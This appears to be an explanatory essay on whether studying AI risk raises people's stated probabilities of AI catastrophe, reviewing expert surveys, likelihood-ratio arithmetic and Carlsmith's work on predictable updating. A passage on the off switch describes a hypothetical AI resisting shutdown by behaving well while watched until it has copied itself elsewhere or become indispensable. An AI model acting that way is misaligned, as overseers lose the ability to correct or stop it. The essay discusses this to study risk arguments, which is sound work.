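# Time spent studying AI risk and stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

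## What the surveys measure and the three explanations

A stated catastrophe probability is the chance a person gives, when asked, that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. People who work on AI safety often call it "P(doom)", for "probability of doom". Answers vary widely. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a survey of machine learning researchers, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at 0%, and nearly half put it at 10% or higher.

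People who have spent more time studying AI risk tend to give higher probabilities of AI catastrophe. They may have learned something from the arguments that raised their estimates. People who already worry may also be more likely to take up the subject and stay with it, or people may adopt the estimates of the community they join. How much weight to give specialists depends on which explanation is right. A high estimate from someone who has read widely is evidence about AI if study raised it for good reasons, but if worried people simply read more, it is mostly evidence about who chose to read.

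### The questions

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys on the subject. It writes to researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, and received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports results from a 2024 round.

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions about an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). For one question, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely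 bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question had three versions, and each respondent saw one at random. The means for those versions come from the preprint of the same title by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

| Event in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" effect, assuming it comes to exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
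| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The four events are not the same. The top row assumes that high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which matters most to people who doubt that it ever will. Someone who gives it a 50% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of causing disaster if it does, should answer 10% to the top question but only about 5% to the one below it, unless less capable systems could also cause the disaster. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey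 Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that not every researcher takes the arrival of high-level machine intelligence for granted.

"Disempowerment" widens the event in the other three rows, because a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their affairs would count. The 100-year limit narrows it.

The mean in the top row is the lowest of the four, even though that question assumes that very powerful machines exist, which should raise the chance of an AI disaster if it has any effect. One plausible reason is that respondents had to divide 100 points among five outcomes instead of filling in a single blank. Another is that some of them may have counted permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad".

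Outside surveys, people choose which event to estimate. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His estimate combined failures of the AI itself with harm from people, organizations and states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him in a passage on the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, which is a much narrower event than the one he described.

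### Why the numbers are soft

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be a more probable cause than AI advances in general. Yet the 2022 respondents gave the narrower event a median probability of 10% and the broader one 5%. AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be noise, since each question went to a different random group of only about 150 people. It also suggested that the gap could come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a story more likely because it fits a familiar picture.

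The same gap appeared again in 2023 with much larger groups, which is evidence that it isn't just noise. But the gap is smaller than the medians make it look. In 2023, 47% of the people who saw the broad version answered 10% or higher, compared with 51% of those who saw the loss-of-control version. That four-point difference doubled the median from 5% to 10% because hardly anyone answered between those two numbers, so the medians partly reflect which round numbers people prefer.

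Format can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example, a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in different ways. The estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million, and were much lower when the graduates first saw example odds of other improbable events.

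Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may shift less because of their expertise and quantitative training. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher numbers. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the link between thinking about AI risk and giving higher numbers is itself what needs explaining. If worried people are more likely to think about AI risk, we can't learn much from their high answers about how practice with small probabilities affects estimates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

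Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the alignment or control of AI systems. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation all came up more often. This is consistent with the 5% median, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about a nearer harm such as fraud. But it suggests that few researchers would bring up extinction unprompted.

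Comparing surveys is therefore risky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range from an audience at Harvard before the event began, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The organizers adapted the question the researchers had answered, but they added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank. The audience had also chosen to come, and more than two years had passed. The paper lists all of these as likely reasons for the gap, but the two medians don't show how much each contributed.

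Some critics doubt that the answers mean much. Dietterich told Scientific American that he does not think most respondents perform a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the questions don't specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify treating the answers as accurate to the nearest percentage point.

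Question format can raise or lower the probabilities people state, but this matters less for the link between study and worry. If two groups answer the same question in the same survey, the format should shift both groups' answers in the same direction. The groups may still interpret the question differently. Someone who has read about AI risk for years may take "future AI advances" to mean machines that pursue goals of their own, while a newcomer pictures a better chatbot. They would then be judging the probability of different events.

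### Measuring time spent

Time spent is harder to measure than the estimates, and researchers have used several proxies for it. The most common is how much thought people say they have given the subject. AI Impacts asks respondents how much they have thought about the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines" and offers five answers, each with an example. "Very little" means that they can't remember thinking about it, "a little" that it has come up in conversation a few times, and "a moderate amount" that they read something about it now and again. "A lot" is explained as "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", and "a great deal" means that the subject has been a particular interest.

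These answers are quick to collect and nearly everyone can give one, but they don't measure hours, and a confident person could form "my own views" in an afternoon. They also don't show what people read, so respondents who know the subject only through its critics can't be told apart from those who know it only through its advocates. "Social impacts" is also broad, so an economist who has spent years on automation and wages could honestly answer "a great deal" without ever having considered extinction.

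Another approach is to check what people know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about their exposure to core concepts of AI safety. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Familiarity with specific concepts is harder to exaggerate than having given the subject "a lot of thought". But people often pick up a field's vocabulary from those who use it, so a familiarity score reflects whom they spend time with as well as how much they have studied.

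Survey teams can also ask whether people have encountered the arguments before. This is simple, but it groups people who have heard one podcast with people who have done ten years of research. Studies that pay people to work on the question for a set time come closest to measuring hours, because the organizers decide who studies what and for how long. But the groups are small, and a few weeks of assigned reading may not resemble a career in the field.

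Years in the field usually measure time spent on AI, not time spent on AI risk. An engineer may train neural networks for twenty years without reading a single argument that they could cause extinction, and a philosopher who has never trained a network may know every such argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to safety concepts. Whether experts are more worried than other people depends on what they are expert in. In the 2023 survey, respondents with very long careers in their field were, if anything, less likely to see a serious chance of disaster, while those who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates.

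### One moment or several years

Almost all of this evidence is cross-sectional, meaning that it compares different people at one time, so it cannot show whether any of them changed their mind. Measuring within-person change, the difference between one person's earlier and later estimates, requires asking the same person twice.

The median chance respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, but mostly different people answered each time, so many individuals could have raised their estimates while others lowered theirs. To track changes in individuals' answers, AI Impacts included a "matched panel" in its 2022 round. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a similar 2019 survey by another team, and gave them the questions they had answered before.

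Suppose Ana has read about AI risk for three years and puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%, while her colleague Ben has read nothing about it and puts it at 5%. A survey today would record the 15-point gap between them, which any of the three explanations could produce.

Learning means that the content of arguments or evidence changes a person's estimate. Under this explanation, Ana also said 5% three years ago, then read the case for danger and found it stronger than she had expected.

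Self-selection means that people who already give high estimates are more likely to study AI risk. On this explanation, Ana began reading because she already put the probability at 20%, and nothing she read has changed her estimate.

Socialization means that the views, norms or rewards of the people around someone change that person's estimate. On this account, Ana said 5% until she joined a team where everyone said 20%, and she came to say 20% too.

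Besides self-selection, drop-out raises the average estimate among people who study AI risk, because those who find the case weak leave the subject. Suppose four people start reading, with estimates of 2%, 4%, 14% and 20%, which average 10%. If the two with the lowest estimates lose interest and stop, the average among those still reading is 17%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that more thought presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think a lot about AI because they are concerned, and that their survey cannot separate the two. A larger sample would not help, since all of these explanations predict the same answers.

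Ana's answer from three years ago would help distinguish the explanations. If it was 20%, her reading did not cause her worry. If it was 5%, self-selection cannot explain the rise, but learning and socialization both can, because she met the arguments and the people who believe them at about the same time. Separating those two would require something like giving people the arguments without introducing them to the people who believe them. All three explanations can also be true at once. Ana may have started at 10%, already more worried than Ben, then moved to 15% because of what she read and to 20% because of the people she worked with.

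## Survey evidence that longer thought goes with higher estimates

Ana, Ben and the 15-point gap between them are invented. Among real AI researchers, the gap between those who have thought a lot about advanced AI and those who have hardly thought about it is probably much smaller. The most striking published figures for this gap almost certainly contain a mistake.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

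Grace and colleagues compare 621 respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines with 1,113 who had given "a lot" or "a great deal". The comparison leaves out everyone who answered "a moderate amount". For each group, the paper gives median probabilities, but not means, and the share of people who put more than 10% on the best and worst outcomes.

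| Answer in the 2023 survey | Little thought | Much thought |
|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
| Median for "on balance good" | 30% | 25% |
| Median for "more or less neutral" | 20% | 20% |
| Median for "on balance bad" | 12% | 15% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Median for extinction or permanent disempowerment (a separate question) | 5% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely good" more than 10%, as published | 68% | 41% |
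| Share giving "extremely bad" more than 10%, as published | 34% | 71% |

The bottom row contradicts other figures in the same paper, although it seems to show an enormous difference and Grace and colleagues cite it as evidence that people who had thought more gave higher numbers. If 71% of a group put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, the group's median must be above 10%, but the paper gives it as 5%. In the row above, the share is too low for the reported median. If only 41% of the group put more than 10% on an extremely good outcome, the median can't be 15%.

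The bottom row also doesn't fit the survey's overall result. About 38% of the 2,704 people who answered the question, or about 1,030, gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%. If the table were right, its two groups would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving only about 30 (3%) of the roughly 970 people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount. That would make this group ten times less likely to give a high number than people who had barely considered the question, which is hard to believe.

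The 41% and the 71% were most likely swapped. If so, 41% of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" a high probability, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The medians would then make sense, and the share among people in the middle would be about 37%, between the other two. The label should probably also read "10% or more", because the group that had thought little could not otherwise have a median of 10% for "extremely good". This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the journal version that Grace and colleagues published in October 2025 has the same figures as the 2024 preprint.

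The corrected gap would be seven points instead of 37, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 12 points by a standard calculation. With groups this large, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the link is much weaker than it appears from the published shares.

Answers to the separate question about extinction or permanent disempowerment show a similar pattern. People's preference for round numbers again exaggerates the difference between the medians, which are 9% and 5%.

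People who had thought more also gave a higher median probability to an "extremely good" outcome, and a lower one to an outcome that was merely "on balance good". This doesn't fit the idea that studying the subject simply makes people gloomier. People who have thought about machines that can do every human job may expect large effects, good or bad. The pattern could also come from the answer options, since AI Impacts explains "a lot" as having thought enough to have one's own views, and someone with a strong opinion in either direction would naturally pick that answer.

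### Earlier and later surveys

In the rest of the AI Impacts series, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5% as the subject became better known, although AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that a similar survey by another team found 2%.

Grace and colleagues report that other measures fell between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome dropped from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and many prominent researchers signed open letters about the dangers of AI, so AI researchers presumably spent more time thinking about the subject. If more thought reliably led to higher estimates, these figures should have risen.

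This is only weak evidence against the link. The survey did not establish that respondents had thought more in 2023 than in 2022, and news about AI may have made them more hopeful for other reasons. AI Impacts also invited authors from six conferences and journals in 2023 instead of two, although authors from the original two gave similar answers to the rest. The mean answer to the broadest question about extinction or disempowerment hardly changed, from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023.

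The share of researchers who said society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. So people can take a risk more seriously without raising the probability they give it.

The 2024 survey probably asked again how much thought respondents had given the topic, since AI Impacts says it uses almost identical questions every year. But AI Impacts' announcement of the results, headlined "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", does not compare respondents by how much thought they had given it. The 2023 survey is still the best evidence from the series.

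### Familiarity with AI safety concepts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew particular ideas. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also contacted about 100 PhD students, about 20 people he knew through LinkedIn, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme where he was working.

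Respondents rated eight terms on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Four terms came from machine learning and ranged from easy ones, such as "logistic regression", to specialized ones, such as "Markov random fields". The other four came from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, and the rest were:

- "The AI alignment problem" is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably.
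- "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them.
- "Coherent extrapolated volition" is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

According to the paper's summary, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, though, that 21% is the share who said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it.

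The experts knew the alignment problem best, with 47% claiming a good knowledge of it, compared with 23% for scalable oversight and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition. But even within their own field, about 41% had never heard of Markov random fields or knew only the name. Experts often don't know specialized terms, and this doesn't by itself show that they have neglected AI risk.

Field then asked how strongly people agreed with nine statements about AI. He did not ask for probabilities, so his results concern general worry and can't show how much higher a well-read person's stated probability of catastrophe would be. People who knew less about instrumental convergence tended to agree more that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was -0.23, which means familiarity with the concept accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers.

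Some of the other differences look bigger. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people in the sample counted as familiar with it, so 15% of them is about four people.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. They tended to want advanced AI sooner and knew less about safety concepts. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.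 They knew more safety concepts and were more likely to work as safety researchers.

The clusters help explain why the disagreement is so hard to settle. People who picture AI as a very good piece of software tend to assume its owner can switch it off, while people who picture an agent with plans ask what it would do to prevent that. The argument for instrumental convergence makes little sense to the first group, because it is about things that have goals. The correlation may arise because reading the literature leads people to see AI as an agent, or because people who already see AI that way are more likely to read the literature.

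People don't divide neatly between these clusters of opinions, though. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Half of the sample also expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, but only 21% knew instrumental convergence well, so many people had evidently arrived at something like the idea without learning its name.

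Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it, but his sample gives this conclusion only limited support. The safety researchers knew the concepts best and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for the academics. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. In a sample of this size, a few people with extreme scores on both measures can produce much of a weak correlation. Field reports the correlation for all respondents together, so it is unclear whether it holds among the academics and engineers alone.

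### How strong is the link?

People who have thought a similar amount about AI risk still disagree widely. In the 2023 survey, the standard deviation of answers to the extinction questions was between 22 and 26 percentage points, depending on the version. On the broadest version, the middle half of answers spanned 19 points. By comparison, the median answers of people who had thought a lot about AI risk and people who had thought little about it differed by four points.

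On the corrected figures, about a third of the researchers who had thought little about the subject gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, while nearly six in ten of those who had thought a lot gave it less than 10%. The amount of thought a researcher reports is therefore a weak predictor of whether their estimate will be at least 10%.

Other differences between people matter as much as length of thought, or more. Grace and colleagues found that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, while those with degrees from Europe and North America gave 5%. Choosing to attend an event on the subject may matter far more than either, judging by the high estimates of the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, although that audience answered a different question at a different time.

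The surveys could be understating the link. Self-rated thought is a crude measure, and random errors in a measure usually weaken its relationship with anything else. The groups are also broad. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023, fewer than 300 people, said they had thought about the subject "a great deal". They make up about a quarter of the group who had thought a lot, so most of that group chose the less demanding option. Grace and colleagues don't give separate results for the top 10%. If estimates climb steeply only among people who have made AI risk a particular interest, the combined results would mostly hide the increase.

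But who chooses to answer a survey could make the link look stronger than it is. AI Impacts says that people in the AI safety community are probably more likely to take part, and that a few wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. These people have thought a lot about AI risk and tend to be worried. Some critics refuse to answer, as Thomas Dietterich did. If informed sceptics decline more often than informed worriers, people who have thought a lot about the risk will look more worried as a group than they are.

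AI Impacts has a good reply to the charge that its headline result is inflated because worried people were more likely to take part. Respondents who had thought little about the subject are unlikely to have taken part out of worry, and their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This makes the 5% figure more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the difference between the groups is free of the same bias, because that difference depends on who took part among those who had thought a lot.

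Memory could also create a link where there is none. Suppose two researchers heard the same talk about AI risk two years ago. One found it alarming and still remembers it, while the other thought it was silly and forgot it within a week. If a survey now asks how much thought they have given the subject, the first may answer "a moderate amount" and the second "very little", even though they spent the same hour on it. Here, worry affected how much thought they reported. Asking about specific concepts, as Field did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since people also remember ideas better when they find them important.

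### Do those who understand AI best worry most?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about AI risk. Hinton and Bengio have both warned that intelligent machines could endanger civilization, while LeCun puts the probability of catastrophe near zero. Differences in technical understanding are unlikely to explain this disagreement, which counts against the popular version of the finding, that the people who understand AI best are the most worried about it.

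The 2023 survey allows a broader test because Grace and colleagues report how many people in each group gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance.

| Group in the 2023 survey | Share giving "extremely bad" at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
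| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Citation counts made almost no difference to how worried respondents were, and the most cited researchers were slightly less worried than average. Respondents with more experience were also less worried. The gap between those with 20 years in their field and all respondents is about ten points, at least as large as the corrected gap between people who had thought a lot and those who had thought little. Age could explain part of this, and so could having seen earlier predictions about AI fail.

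*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also gives little support to the popular claim. Its most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than the others. Industry participants, who are closest to building the systems, were the most inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5, though there were only about 14 of them.

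In a 2022 forecasting study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked specialists for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answers, as quoted by Grace and colleagues, were 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among 15 people who study existential risk in general. This order suggests that higher estimates go more with studying catastrophe than with studying AI, but the groups were so small that the medians' uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

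Defenders of the claim can argue that these measures test the wrong kind of understanding. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, as saying that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Similarly, someone can be excellent at training neural networks without knowing much about how an AI system might escape control.

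The comparison between AI risk specialists and cybersecurity experts is partly fair, so a poll of machine learning researchers should not settle the question. But a cybersecurity expert's judgment can be checked against a long record of break-ins, and no such record exists for human extinction. People may also specialize in a danger because they were already worried about it.

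## First explanation: people learn from the arguments

The simplest explanation for why people who study AI risk give higher estimates is that they learn something from studying it. People usually take this for granted in other fields. If a structural engineer is more worried than the owner about a crack in a wall, the owner assumes this is because the engineer knows something about walls, not because anxious people become engineers.

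Under this explanation, most AI researchers have yet to learn the arguments for AI risk. Most of the experts in Field's survey, for instance, had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This could be why the most cited researchers are no more worried than their colleagues.

Some objections to the idea of AI catastrophe, such as that people could switch off a dangerous machine or that software only does what programmers tell it to do, occur to almost anyone within a minute of hearing the claim, while the answers take some reading to find. A newcomer's estimate therefore already includes much of the case against and little of the case for, so study should tend to raise it. This is the strongest part of the learning explanation, because it gives a reason for people to move in the same direction. But some of the better objections also take study to find, and a reader who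 goes far enough will meet those too.

### An example: the off switch

About 35% of all experts in Field's survey agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. One respondent, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, named this belief.

The standard argument that an AI system might resist being shut down goes back at least to Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Suppose a company gives a system the goal of earning as much money as possible over ten years. The system earns nothing while it is off, so if it can plan ahead, it has a reason to stop people from shutting it down, even if nobody told it to keep itself running and it doesn't fear death or dislike people. It would have the same reason if its goal were to cure a disease or prove theorems. This tendency of different goals to give a system the same intermediate aims is called instrumental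 convergence.

The system also doesn't need to fight anyone for the switch. The objection assumes people will see the system behave badly while they can still stop it. A capable system could work out that bad behavior leads to shutdown, and behave well until it has copied itself to other computers or the company can't operate without it. By then the switch may not work, or no one may be willing to accept the consequences of using it.

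This answer refutes the objection's claim that shutdown will always work, but it doesn't show that shutdown will fail. It applies only to systems that have goals about the future, understand their own situation and are capable enough to act on that understanding.

Researchers have also looked for designs that would make a system accept shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed a robot that is unsure what a person wants and can act, switch itself off, or let the person decide. If the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person, acting is worth +2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is the best option, worth +5 on average, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain that its action is good, and it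 shrinks if the person often makes mistakes.

A reader who gets this far has learned that the quick objection fails, and also that the problem may have a solution. How this changes their estimate depends on what they believed before. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance that someone will build an AI system that would cause a catastrophe unless stopped, and a 10% chance that people would then fail to stop it. Her stated probability of catastrophe is 2%. If the reading convinces her that the chance of failing to stop it is 30%, her estimate rises to 6%, even though she still gives a 20% chance that someone will build such a system.

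### How far an argument should move an estimate

In probability theory, how much evidence should change an estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. An argument is unusual evidence because it may contain no new facts. The evidence is that the argument holds up when the reader looks for a flaw. Suppose a reader thinks they would have a 60% chance of finding an argument this good if AI were going to cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 3.

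The calculation is easiest with odds. An estimate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 49, which is a probability of 3/52, or about 5.8%. A second, independent argument of the same strength raises the odds to 9 to 49, a probability of about 15.5%. So two fairly modest arguments can raise a reader's estimate from 2% to a level that would put them among the more worried AI researchers.

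The estimate should rise less if the two arguments share a premise. Suppose both rely on the premise that advanced AI systems will have goals of their own, and each ratio of 3 is made up of a factor of 2 for this premise and a factor of 1.5 for the rest of the argument. The premise should count only once, so the combined ratio is 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 instead of 9, and the estimate comes to about 8.4%. If the second argument only restates the first, the estimate stays at 5.8%.

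| What a reader at 2% meets | Combined likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One argument | 3 | 5.8% |
| Two independent arguments | 9 | 15.5% |
| Two arguments that share a premise | 4.5 | 8.4% |
| One argument, stated twice | 3 | 5.8% |

Many arguments about AI risk share premises. For example, the answer to the off-switch objection applies instrumental convergence, and both depend on AI systems pursuing goals. Someone who reads ten essays and treats each as an independent argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 would go from 2% to 99.9%, counting the shared premises more than once.

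A book written to make the case for danger will probably contain strong arguments whether or not the danger is real, so finding them there is weaker evidence than finding them in a neutral source. If a reader would have a 90% chance of finding a good argument in such a book in a world heading for catastrophe, and a 60% chance in a safe one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Finding a good argument should then raise an estimate of 2% to about 3%.

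Arguments for safety lower estimates in the same way. One with a ratio of one third would take a reader from 5.8% back to 2%. We therefore can't predict from the arithmetic alone that study will raise estimates. That depends on whether the arguments for danger are stronger, or newer to the reader, than the arguments against.

### Predictable updating

If studying AI risk reliably raises people's estimates, someone who expects a book on the subject to make them more worried should apparently be more worried before reading it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this problem in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), mostly for people who become more worried each time a better AI model comes out.

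He first points out that a good reasoner can sometimes predict which way new evidence will move them, though people often say otherwise. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will settle it, you should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise to 100%. The rule is that your future estimate, averaged over everything you might find out, has to equal your present one. Here a 99% chance of a small rise balances a 1% chance of a fall to zero.

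The rule still limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. If someone's estimate is 2% and they think there is a chance q that it will rise to at least 4%, the average of their future estimates is at least q × 4%, even if the estimate falls to zero in every other case. That average has to be 2%, so q can't be more than 50%. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will multiply by x. A reader at 2% can't consistently be more than about 35% sure that a book will raise their estimate to 5.8%, or more than about 13% sure that it will raise it to 15.5%.

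The limit is strict for very low estimates. Carlsmith applies it to David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of AI risk arguments who had put the probability at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever rise above 0.2%. The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

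Carlsmith also gives an example of how people break the rule. Someone is 80% sure that a future AI model will be frighteningly capable, and would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it were and 10% if it weren't. Their estimate today should be 42%. But the model is a long way off and hard to picture, so they say 20% instead of 50% for the capable case, and their overall estimate comes out at 18%. When the model arrives and is as capable as they expected, they jump to 50%, although they have learned almost nothing because they were already fairly sure it would be this good.

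He thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced, goal-pursuing AI by then at 65%. Together, these meant he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine if such systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he found he would be far more frightened than those numbers implied. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

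Carlsmith is an awkward example for the learning explanation. He had known about AI risk since 2013 and had worked on it for years. His estimate rose because he noticed that two of his own numbers didn't fit with his expected reaction, not because someone showed him a new argument. That counts as learning only if his imagined fear is a better guide than his original calculation.

Someone with a phobia of flying may know that they will think a crash is much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. Similarly, if studying AI risk reliably makes people more worried, their estimates are wrong either before they study or afterward. Newcomers may underestimate the risk until study corrects them, or they may start with the right estimate and have their judgment distorted by study, as the passenger's is by boarding the plane.

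An upward drift also doesn't always mean that someone has reasoned badly, because people can't take account of arguments they haven't met. The ideal reasoner in probability theory already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but real people don't. If you asked a hundred people whether 2,021 is a prime number, many would think it probably is, because it isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. If you then showed them that 43 × 47 = 2,021, everyone's estimate would fall to zero. Their estimates would all move in the same direction because they had all seen the same proof, and nobody would have made a mistake before or after seeing it.

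In the same way, a hundred researchers who read the same strong argument may all become more worried. The rule about expected estimates limits only the changes each of them could have predicted, and none of them could have predicted the content of the argument. Carlsmith makes the related point that people's first estimates seldom come with a worked-out forecast of how they might change. Asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato, someone might say one in 10<sup>50</sup> and a moment later one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Under the rule, this is an astonishing change of mind, but both numbers were improvised. If an old estimate was too low, he thinks it is best to say "oops" and move to the better one, even if the change looks inconsistent.

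The reply works less well for people who know how earlier readers changed their estimates. Someone might learn that ninety of a hundred researchers went from 2% to about 6% after reading a book, while the other ten fell to 1%. Even without knowing what is in the book, she should already be at about 5.5% if she thinks the readers judged it well and that she resembles them. If everyone reasoned like this, newcomers would adopt the estimates of well-read people, and the link between study and worry would mostly disappear. Since there is still a link, many newcomers either don't know that well-read people are more worried or don't trust their judgment. Distrust would be reasonable if the readers were already worried before they started reading.

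Some people with low estimates should expect their worry to rise even if they reason well. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%, although they will still expect to survive.

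Someone who thinks that powerful AI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, is in a similar position and should expect to grow more worried as it approaches. But the rise in the boat example is only two points, which is too small to explain a jump from 2% to 15%. It also comes from events in the world, not from arguments that were already available.

### Can thinking about a catastrophe make it seem likelier?

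Psychologists have known for decades that people find an event more probable after simply imagining it. People who read about AI risk may therefore be responding to more than the quality of the arguments, which would make the flying phobia a reasonable comparison.

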